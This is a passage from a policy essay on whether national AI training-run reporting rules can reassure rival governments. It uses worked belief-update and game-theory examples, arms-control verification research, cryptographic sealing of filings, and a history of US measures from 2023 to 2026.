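A reporting rule can look like a state's inventory of a strategic industry. The 2024 US proposal covered large computing clusters as well as models, and would have required the clusters' owners to report each one's location and computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), refers in its subtitle to "defense-relevant capabilities at the frontier of AI research and development". A foreign defence ministry could easily conclude that the US was listing what it might use in a conflict.

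If racing governments want these inventories more than restrained ones do, adopting the rule is bad news. Suppose that 80% of racing governments adopt it but only 50% of restrained ones, the reverse of the rates in the first example. The rival's belief that the government is restrained would fall from 30% to

(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 21%

Patell and Guest also worry that some of their own proposals, such as tighter oversight of secret weapons programmes or a revised directive on autonomous weapons, might lead rivals to think the US had learned something new about what AI could do. They still think the gains from showing restraint probably outweigh this risk, at least for secret weapons programmes, because a change in oversight is only weak evidence that the US is close to a decisive advantage. The same could be true of reporting rules. A government could also make a reporting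 rule less alarming by giving the filings to a civilian safety regulator and leaving the defence industry out of the rule's stated purpose.

A rival that believes the rule is for safety may see it as a handicap to exploit. American politicians themselves describe AI regulation as a handicap. In the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump credited the country's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". A rival that agreed could respond to a strict American rule by speeding up while American developers spent time on paperwork. A heavier burden would make the rule more believable as a signal, but it would also give the rival a bigger opening.

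Whether the rival would take that opening depends on what it could gain by racing alone. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly every mental task) could lead to war, loss of control over the AI, or a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning country. They conclude that each side would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, a situation known as a trust dilemma.

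In their example, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let r be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is the better choice when

10r ≥ 2r + 1 × (1 − r)

which means that r must be at least 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs even a suspicious rival should hold back, and it has no reason to exploit the handicap.

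The result changes quickly if racing alone becomes more attractive. If the lone racer gets 9.5 instead of 2, the rival needs to be about 67% sure that the other side will hold back before it is better off holding back too. If the lone racer gets 12, the rival does better by racing whatever it expects the other side to do, which is the classic prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance doesn't help in that case, because the rival would race even if it were convinced that the other side would hold back. The argument about handicaps therefore depends on whether the rival's leaders think that winning the race would itself be dangerous.

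### The danger of showing the filings

Governments could answer many of these objections by showing the filings to their rivals. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states seldom agree to this kind of openness. An arms agreement needs monitoring that reveals enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

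The main example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The obstruction left other countries unconvinced that Iraq had permanently disarmed, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal its military weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage without letting inspectors in.

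Coe and Vaynman also calculate how good monitoring has to be. Suppose a state that has agreed not to arm considers doing so in secret. Each attempt costs it 1 and has a 10% chance of success, and having the new weapons would be worth 50 more to it than being caught and punished. As long as it keeps the agreement, it enjoys a reward worth 20, which it loses if the other side detects the attempt or the weapons appear. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the state has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection, t, satisfies

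(0.10 + 0.90t) × 20 ≥ 0.10 × 50 − 1

The chance of detection then needs to be only about 11%, but it would need to be about 57% if each attempt had a 30% chance of success. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring. A filing that stays in a regulator's office does not directly improve a rival's chance of detecting anything, so the rival has to see the filing or rely on its own intelligence.

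If a rival saw the filings, the cluster locations and security details that the 2024 US proposal asked for could help it sabotage the clusters or steal the models. Leaving out those details would make the filings safer to share, but the rival would find it harder to tell whether the filings were complete. Coe and Vaynman add that even voluntary reports can let a reader infer things the sender did not mean to disclose.

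Katzke and Futerman accept that this trade-off probably rules out arms control for AI in general. Military and civilian systems look so alike that inspectors would have to examine them closely, and both are so widespread in the economy and the armed forces that inspectors would come across many other secrets. A superintelligence project might be easier to monitor. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites can already see, so watching their construction would reveal nothing new. Governments could also keep the training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI. If both sides strongly prefer mutual restraint, monitoring can be far from perfect and still give each of them enough confidence.

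Existing reporting rules apply to a much broader class of models. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP covers commercial systems that businesses and armed forces already use, so most filings fall into the category that Katzke and Futerman consider hard to monitor. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but they can't easily show whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Katzke and Futerman also warn that monitoring would become harder if developers learned to spread a training run across many sites or to achieve the same results with much less computing power.

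## The case for filings as groundwork for later verification

Governments that agreed to limit training would have to tell each other what their data centres' chips are doing, because satellites cannot show it. Supporters of a third position value domestic filings as preparation for such reporting. They accept that a confidential filing reassures no rival today. But a later agreement would need a common way to measure training runs, records of past runs, and officials who understand both. A domestic reporting rule can start to produce them years before rivals are ready to negotiate.

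Under such an agreement, each government would make a declaration about its own activities to another state or an international body. Someone other than that government would then verify the declaration by checking that it is correct and complete.

Verifying training runs may take much the same technical work at home and abroad. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one monitoring system designed for both. A company would use it to prove to its regulator that its training runs followed the rules. Under an international agreement, a country could use the same kinds of records and tests to prove compliance to a foreign government or an international inspectorate.

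### From a filing to a checked declaration

Governments would have to count compute in the same way before they could compare declarations. Suppose the developer of the invented model, whose main run took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, uses another 3 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and 5 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data. A regulator that counts only the main run would record 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. One that follows the European Commission's guidelines would count all three and record 1.04 × 10^26. If both countries set their threshold at 10^26, the developer would have to report the model only in the second country. If developers listed each part separately, a foreign authority could work out the total by its own rule.

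The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025; not yet formally peer reviewed) proposes that, under an international agreement, anyone who owns or uses clusters of thousands of high-end AI chips would have to declare the clusters and what they use them for. The declaration of use would include the models' weights, training data and code, which is far more than current filings contain.

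To protect these secrets, Baker and colleagues suggest running the inspectors' tests on secured machines that reveal little more than a verdict. They consider a list of clusters less sensitive, because a competitor could not copy a model from it. The United States and the Soviet Union shared similar information when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

To check that a declaration is correct, inspectors could repeat some of the work. In Shavit's design, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of part of the model in training. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors rerun parts of the transcript to see whether they get the same result as the snapshot. They may need only a small sample of chips. If a forbidden run had used 25,000 of 100,000 declared chips,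 the chance that 11 chips picked at random would all miss it is

0.75^11 ≈ 4%

This assumes that every chip keeps an accurate log. Many older chips lack the security features to guarantee that, and inspectors would also have to do the reruns in a computing facility that both sides trust.

Inspectors also have to rule out undeclared work on declared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting, in which inspectors add up the chip time they have confirmed and work out whether enough is left over for a violation. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips provides 36.5 million chip-days a year. At half of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.3 million chip-days, or 6.4% of the total. Inspectors who could account for 94% of the cluster's time would rule out a hidden run of that size. For a country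 with a million such chips, they would have to account for more than 99%.

In another of Scher and Thiergart's methods, inspectors would limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. This method would not require a record of what the chips did.

Filings are least useful for checking whether a declaration is complete. If inspectors would catch a false report about a declared run 95% of the time but a hidden cluster only 30% of the time, a government that wanted to cheat would hide a cluster, and better filings would not change its chance of being caught. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. States would report their data centres and chip counts to a registry, inspectors would check a random sample,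 and cameras would show whether chips left the building. Scher and Thiergart think a registry could be technically ready within a year, but that secure location checks built into the chips are at least two years away. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and no central authority has tracked them.

Baker and colleagues list six sources of evidence, which they call layers. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify a whole agreement.

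| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The chips' own logs | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, plus reruns of declared work | Unsolved technical problems and the need for trusted clusters |
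| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who come forward | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff who answer inspectors' questions | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Third parties find it hard to check |

The three layers that rely on people need no new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work. Domestic rules could support them now. An engineer who knows that a filing contains a false figure has something specific to report, and officials who have spent years reading filings would know what to ask in an interview.

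The records behind a filing would probably be more useful for later verification than the filing itself. Inspectors in 2030 could do little with a compute figure from 2026 if the developer had thrown away the transcript of the run. They might have to repeat the entire run to check the figure, and even that might not work. A rule that made developers keep their transcripts, without sending them to anyone, could do more for a later agreement than one that only collected figures.

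### Belfield's sequence

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes, as a first step, that companies tell their own governments before they begin a very large training run. Over time, governments could also demand a risk assessment and perhaps require approval before the run. The largest data centres would send usage reports to auditors, who might eventually inspect the sites.

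Government AI safety institutes would meanwhile share information across borders, such as, in Belfield's example, that a certain company intends to begin training on 1 September. The institutes' cooperation could grow into an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would first set common standards, then monitor whether companies and states followed them, and finally try out data centre inspections. States would have a strong reason to join, because a separate agreement would stop countries without approved rules from importing the most advanced chips.

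The IAEA's history supports an early start. The agency was founded in 1957, and its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its model agreement on inspections took about another thirteen years. But Belfield also notes that the US and the Soviet Union reached arms agreements in the early 1970s without on-site inspections, which the Soviets opposed. Both countries relied instead on satellites, overflights, seismographs and spies. Rivals need less groundwork to limit something as visible as a missile silo than to limit a training run.

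Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China. He cites general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to American controls on chip exports, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. His sequence might then produce verified declarations among friendly governments while leaving out the rival they worry about most. The United States has also repealed the notification requirement that he expected to build on.

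### Sealing a filing now and opening it later

A government might be willing to show a rival a filing in three years but not today. It can hand over a fingerprint of the filing now and use it later to prove that the document has not changed. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a hash function computes from a document of any length. Changing a single digit in the document produces a different fingerprint. With a secure hash function, nobody can in practice recover the document from its fingerprint or find two documents with the same one.

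Glaser and Philippe suggested the idea for nuclear arsenals in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), because most states were reluctant to make an initial declaration. Philippe, Glaser and Felten applied it to North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). The United States wanted a full list of the country's nuclear sites, but North Korea had reason to fear the Americans would use it as a target list. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole list with one string of characters and reveal the sites one at a time as talks progressed.

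The same method would work for AI. Suppose a regulator holds four filings. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters, while a real one would typically have 64.

| Filing | Training compute (FLOP) | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 × 10^25 | 7c1e |
| B | 9.6 × 10^25 | 02ab |
| C | 2.3 × 10^26 | e94f |
| D | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5d30 |

The regulator hashes the fingerprints of A and B together and gets b816. It does the same with C and D and gets 31c7. It then hashes b816 and 31c7 together and gets a05d. It gives the rival only a05d.

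Three years later, the regulator opens filing C by giving the rival C, 5d30 and b816. The rival hashes C to get e94f, combines that with 5d30 to get 31c7, and combines that with b816 to get a05d. The result matches the string it received three years earlier, so C is the document that the regulator sealed. The rival has learned nothing about what A, B and D contain. If the regulator had lowered the figure in C to 9 × 10^25, the final string would not have matched.

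Hashed filings need protection against guessing. If a filing gives its compute figure to two significant figures, as the EU's notice does, there are only 180 possible values from 10^25 to 10^27. A rival that could guess the rest of the form could hash all 180 versions and see which one matched. To prevent this, the regulator would add a long random number to each filing before hashing it, and reveal the number only when it opened the filing. Philippe and colleagues would also include a random number chosen by the other side, to prove that the filing was hashed after that number was chosen. Including the previous hash in each new one would commit the government to its whole series of declarations.

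This proves that nobody altered the document, but its figures could have been false from the start. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to find out whether the declaration is correct. If the United States suspected that North Korea had an undeclared nuclear site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether that location was on the sealed list. If it was, inspectors would visit later as planned; if not, they would carry out a special inspection. A government that suspected an undeclared data centre abroad could likewise ask whether it was on a sealed list of clusters.

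More recent cryptography may let a state prove something about a sealed document without opening it. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a system in which a country proves that its secret warhead data comply with a treaty's limits. A government could similarly prove that no figure in its sealed filings exceeds 10^26 FLOP, although the proof would not show that the figures are accurate.

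A government could also begin without a treaty. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) describe how a state could limit its land-based missiles on its own and prove it. The state would seal a declaration of which silos were empty, then use a public source of random numbers to choose which ones to open to satellite cameras. Patton and Podvig warn that ordinary voluntary transparency is open to challenge because the state decides what to release. Their method instead relies on a fixed public procedure and on images that anyone can obtain. A regulator could choose which filings to open in the same random way, but outsiders could not use satellite images to check a compute figure.

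Sealing filings early still has some value. A government that started sealing them in 2026 could not rewrite its record in 2030 to suit the terms of a new agreement. Old compute figures also become less sensitive. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a run from three years ago would be less than a hundredth the size of the latest one. However, the location of a cluster could be just as useful to a saboteur three years later.

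### The OECD's public reports

Companies already report on their AI practices through a voluntary international framework, which opened in February 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs it for the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 countries launched this process in 2023 and agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD promises on its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page to publish the reports, so a rival can read them.

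By 4 May 2026, 25 organisations had published reports, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. Later that month, OECD (2026) reported that more than 50 companies had pledged to report. The OECD was then launching a second version of the reporting framework, meant to attract smaller firms and companies that use AI as well as those that develop large models. Its forms are simpler and have more closed questions, according to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, a French trade-press report.

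Under the framework, companies describe how they handle governance, security and risk, but they do not register training runs or clusters. They must report at least once a year, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, so a 90-day run could start and finish between two reports. Companies vouch for the accuracy of their own answers, which the OECD does not certify. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* names ten American and Japanese companies that pledged to join the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Fujitsu.

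The OECD's reporting channel could still be useful for verification later, because companies are getting used to answering the same questions in several countries. The OECD would have to add questions about training runs and computing clusters and give someone the power to check the answers.

### Common definitions and confidentiality

Belfield wrote in 2024 that compute thresholds had all settled around 10^26 FLOP, but the EU's is 10^25. The EU could still supply the information that an agreement with a 10^26 threshold needed, because every model above 10^26 is also above 10^25. A regulator with a 10^26 threshold could not do the same for an agreement set at 10^25.

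The EU's lower threshold also fits the verification research better. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI development as using thousands of high-end chips for several months. At half of peak speed, 5,000 H100 chips would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A developer would have to report that run under the EU's threshold but not the American one.

Belfield expects companies to resist giving slightly different information to a dozen governments, so they have their own reason to want common definitions. But an agreement might not be about training compute at all. Scher and Thiergart think it may have to cover how developers run their models or improve them after the main training, in which case today's thresholds would be a poor starting point.

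Confidentiality may be harder to settle than definitions. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU that have signed arrangements guaranteeing adequate protection. A rival government suspected of stealing trade secrets probably could not get such an arrangement, though an ally probably could. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security had promised to keep its filings confidential.

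Sealed filings avoid part of this problem, since a properly made fingerprint reveals nothing about a filing's contents. Opening a filing to a rival would still require the developer's consent or a law that allowed it. Legislators could write the reporting rule to let the regulator open filings to a treaty partner after a fixed number of years, so that developers would know the terms before they filed.

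## US reporting rules since 2023 and whether they lasted long enough to be believed

A reporting rule can reassure a rival only if the rival expects the rule to last. A government deciding whether to slow its own AI programme has to plan several years ahead, because data centres and chip supplies take that long to arrange. If it thinks a foreign rule has a 25% chance of repeal each year, it gives the rule only a 42% chance (0.75³) of lasting three years. In the United States, one president created a federal duty to report training runs by executive order, and the next president ended it the same way less than fifteen months later.

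### What the 2023 order required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to, had to report on them. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

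A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that threaten security. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. Nobody can measure such abilities before training, so Biden's order used computing thresholds until the Commerce Department set its own. The department proposed changes in 2024.

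| | Order of 2023 | Proposed rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, most models | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Training compute, models trained mainly on biological sequences | Above 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical top speed | 10^20 operations a second | Above 10^20 operations a second |
| Links between the cluster's machines | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
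| Cluster's location | A single data centre | No condition |

A cluster would need about 101,000 H100 chips to reach 10^20 operations a second. At half that speed, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. The hypothetical run in the earlier examples used only 25,000 chips, so the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster. The developer would have had to report the run itself if it had lasted four more days.

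Companies had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected it from interference, who owned and held the model weights, and how they kept the weights secure. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to report only those they had already run on certain dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking, so a company that had run none had no test results to report.

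Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report, by name, any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have to pass on the same information. Until the department set its own criteria, the rule would cover runs above 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the order's conditions. This part of the order relied on emergency powers against foreign hackers.

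Foreign governments would have learned little about American restraint from the cloud duty. It was meant to let the US see what foreign companies were training, and a government racing to build AI would want that information at least as much as a restrained one.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security sent its compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to the companies it had identified as developing or planning the models in question. In September it proposed a permanent rule (89 FR 73612) and gave the public until 11 October to comment.

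Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, each covering the next six months. A company planning to start a large run on 1 October 2025 would have included it in its April and July notices. The bureau would then have sent its questions. The company would have had 14 days to correct any incomplete answers and seven days to answer any further questions.

A company that stopped making large runs would have had to keep filing for seven more quarters, affirming each time that it had nothing to report. These notices would have resembled the public record of silence described earlier, but the bureau would have kept them confidential.

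The proposal also settled some definitions that a later agreement would need. Training included fine-tuning, and multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counted as two operations, which is the convention behind the formula 6 × P × D. The duty applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. The definition did not mention government agencies, so it would have done little to reassure a rival worried about a secret state project.

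The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal seems never to have become a binding rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as neither enacted nor finalised, based on a copy from 15 November 2024. Biden's order, which had directed the bureau to collect the reports, lapsed nine weeks after that date. It is unclear whether the bureau ever formally withdrew the proposal. The bureau publicly described only one round of compulsory filing, the January survey, which it called a pilot in its press release.

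### Five thousand hours a year

The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, filing would cost the industry $1 million a year, or about $67,000 per company. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, so a company that made one such run a year would spend about 0.1% as much on filing as on computing. Even if the bureau had underestimated the work tenfold, that share would be about 1%.

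With a burden this small, it is hard to argue that the rule could have helped a rival tell a restrained government from a racing one. In the earlier example, a racing government didn't adopt the rule because it would have delayed its developers, but two months of one employee's time would not noticeably delay a leading developer. The developer might worry more about leaks or about what officials would do with the information, but the bureau's estimate covers only the hours.

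The threshold also affected few companies, or none, when the bureau proposed the rule, because the bureau noted that all or virtually all models then in use had required fewer than 10^26 operations. A foreign reader could have concluded that the US government had agreed to burden only training runs that no company was yet doing. The 10^26 threshold would soon have covered at least one model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but the order had been revoked by then.

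### What the Defense Production Act told a foreign reader

Biden could impose the reporting duty without a new law because the Defense Production Act already let the president collect information from industry. It also lets officials issue subpoenas, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. These powers should have made the filings more believable to anyone who worried that American companies would lie to their own government.

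The act's purpose was less reassuring, because it allows such collection to support the "national defense", which it defines to include military production, homeland security, critical infrastructure and space. Congress also wrote into the act that American industry's international competitiveness affects the country's ability to defend itself. The bureau planned to run the AI survey under an existing programme that studies industries for the Defense Department, the armed services and other agencies. A foreign official could reasonably expect military planners to use the results.

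But a restrained president would have had to use much the same military language. If the only available power to demand reports is a defence power, government lawyers will justify the reports on defence grounds, whatever the president mainly wants them for. Both types of government would therefore cite military needs at about the same rate, so hearing them cited should change a rival's estimate of which type it faces very little. A foreign ministry without some knowledge of American law might still take the military language at face value.

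The act also forbids officials to publish what companies submit, unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. A president could in principle have used this exception to show some filings to a rival without a treaty, on the grounds that avoiding an arms race served American security. But the president would probably have picked the most flattering filings, so the rival would have discounted them. To be convincing, the president would have had to commit in advance to a method of selection, such as the random draw that Patton and Podvig propose for missile silos.

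### The repeal

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, after it had lasted 448 days. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The earlier belief example can show what a repeal does to a rival's estimate. The rival began with a 30% belief that the government was restrained, and the adoption of a reporting rule raised this to 41%. Suppose that restrained governments later repeal such a rule 20% of the time and racing ones 70% of the time. These rates are invented, like the others. After a repeal, the rival's belief is

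(0.24 × 0.20) / (0.24 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.70) ≈ 16%

Here 0.24 and 0.35 are the first example's figures for a restrained adopter and a racing adopter. The rival ends up less trusting than if the government had never adopted a rule and the rival had learned nothing.

| What the rival has seen | Belief that the government is restrained |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| Adoption | 41% |
| Adoption, then repeal | 16% |
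| Adoption, then survival | 65% |

The last row uses the same rates. If restrained governments keep the rule 80% of the time and racing ones 30% of the time, seeing the rule survive raises the rival's confidence that the government is restrained to about 65%. That is above the 50% at which the rival in the earlier example would slow down. With these numbers, a rival learns more from a rule's survival than from its adoption.

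The damage from a repeal depends on how differently restrained and unrestrained governments behave. If restrained governments repealed the rule 44% of the time instead of 20%, adoption followed by repeal would return the rival's estimate that the government is restrained to about 30%.

### A change of government as an excuse

Defenders of the American record can reply that no one deceived anyone. Biden adopted the rule, and Trump, who held different views, repealed it after winning an election. The calculation above treats the United States as a single actor with a fixed character, so it counts Trump's decision as evidence about Biden's sincerity.

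Suppose instead that the rival judges each administration separately. The repeal then reveals nothing about Biden. But the rival also cannot carry over to Trump any trust it gained from Biden's order. If it starts again at 30% and uses the same repeal rates, its belief that Trump's government is restrained becomes

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.70) ≈ 11%

The reply clears Biden, but it leaves the rival with even less trust in the government it now has to deal with.

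A foreign rival would have good reason to see the repeal as a decision to go faster, even though new presidents often cancel their opponents' orders and Trump revoked many of Biden's that day. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal the AI order in particular, on the grounds that it held back innovation. In a June 2026 order, Trump took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers. Without this evidence, the repeal would have told a rival little about AI policy. If restrained presidents cancel their opponents' orders 80% of the time and racing ones 95% of the time, a rival's belief that the president is restrained falls only from 30% to about 27%.

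Even if the new president cancelled the order only out of habit, that habit makes it harder to reassure a rival with reporting rules. If most new presidents cancel the other party's orders, a rival should expect a reporting rule made by executive order to last until the next change of party. This is the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe.

Repeal also weakens the case that filings lay the groundwork for later inspections. The bureau has the answers it collected in early 2024, but no continuing federal record of the larger runs that followed. A later president could restart reporting under the Defense Production Act, which did not depend on Biden's order. Inspectors checking the missing years would then have to rely on whatever records the developers had chosen to keep.

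### The June 2026 order and early access to models

Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because of concerns about a similar policy, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that an earlier outline would have given the government 90 days with a new model. The final order allows up to 30 days.

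The order is voluntary for developers and applies almost entirely to the release of models. It has no compute threshold and no provision for reporting training runs, and the 30 days are counted back from the planned date of release to trusted partners. Developers can ask whether a model still under development would qualify for early access, which is the only part of the process that can begin before the model is finished. Because the test is hacking ability, a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would not qualify if it were poor at hacking, even if the training run worried a foreign government.

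The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also saw a continuing shift in focus from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, to protecting AI from outside threats like cyberattacks.

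The text of a rule can send rivals a signal only if they can read it. They could read all of Biden's order and the rule that the Commerce Department proposed under it. The June order told officials to design a framework for early access by 1 August and to set a classified standard for choosing models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) noted a report that the White House had shared a draft framework with the leading AI companies, but the public still could not see one at the end of July. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates of AI policy were still urging Trump to release it.

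Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. A rival who read both documents would see that the US government wanted to get early access to powerful models and to use them.

That summer, the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and around the end of June it lifted export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These restrictions went much further than any reporting rule because they stopped people from using a product. But they applied to finished models and ended within weeks, so a rival could learn little from them about what American companies would train next.

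### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

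Unlike the June order, the accord covers training. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, companies are expected to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and after deployment. The results go to each company's own board, and no public authority receives a report. The accord names no government auditor and no common method of testing, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

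The accord is also easy to leave. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", and that its measures could later become law. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A foreign government looking for restraint would find the commitment to press ahead discouraging.

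The accord may be more useful to competing firms. The six companies can ask one another about their auditors at the regular meetings, which foreign competitors do not attend, and a company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment in front of the others.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal statute would be harder to undo than an order or an accord. Suppose each presidential election has a 50% chance of bringing in a president who opposes a reporting rule. If the president can end the rule alone, it has a 25% chance of surviving two elections. If the president also needs Congress to agree, and Congress would agree 20% of the time, the chance of repeal at each election falls to 10% and the chance of surviving two rises to 81%. A president could still quietly leave a statute unenforced.

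Congress had not passed such a statute by December 2026, but it had a serious proposal. On 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* lists safety testing, independent audits, transparency reports and whistleblower protection among the draft's provisions. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

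The draft was split into 11 bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It would make companies that train such models publish information about them, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. The duties would vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

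Neither list of duties includes advance notice of a training run. The bill would apply to companies because they train powerful models, but most of what they would have to publish or report concerns existing models and past incidents. A rival could read the published parts, which is more than Biden's order offered. But it would not learn that a much larger run was due to start in six months, and the US government might not either.

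In November the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

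The new requirement would bring the bill closer to covering what a rival most wants to know. A government that fears another country will suddenly pull ahead in AI has more reason to care about machines speeding up research than about a chatbot's safety record. The effect on a rival would depend largely on who could see the disclosures. A public statement that a company had started to automate its research could reassure a rival if it described limits on the work, but it could equally persuade the rival to hurry.

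The table sets the federal measures side by side.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Stage it concerns | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | Revoked in January 2025 | Training, including planned runs | Commerce Department |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed in June 2026, voluntary | Release | National Security Agency and other agencies |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Training and release | The company's own board |
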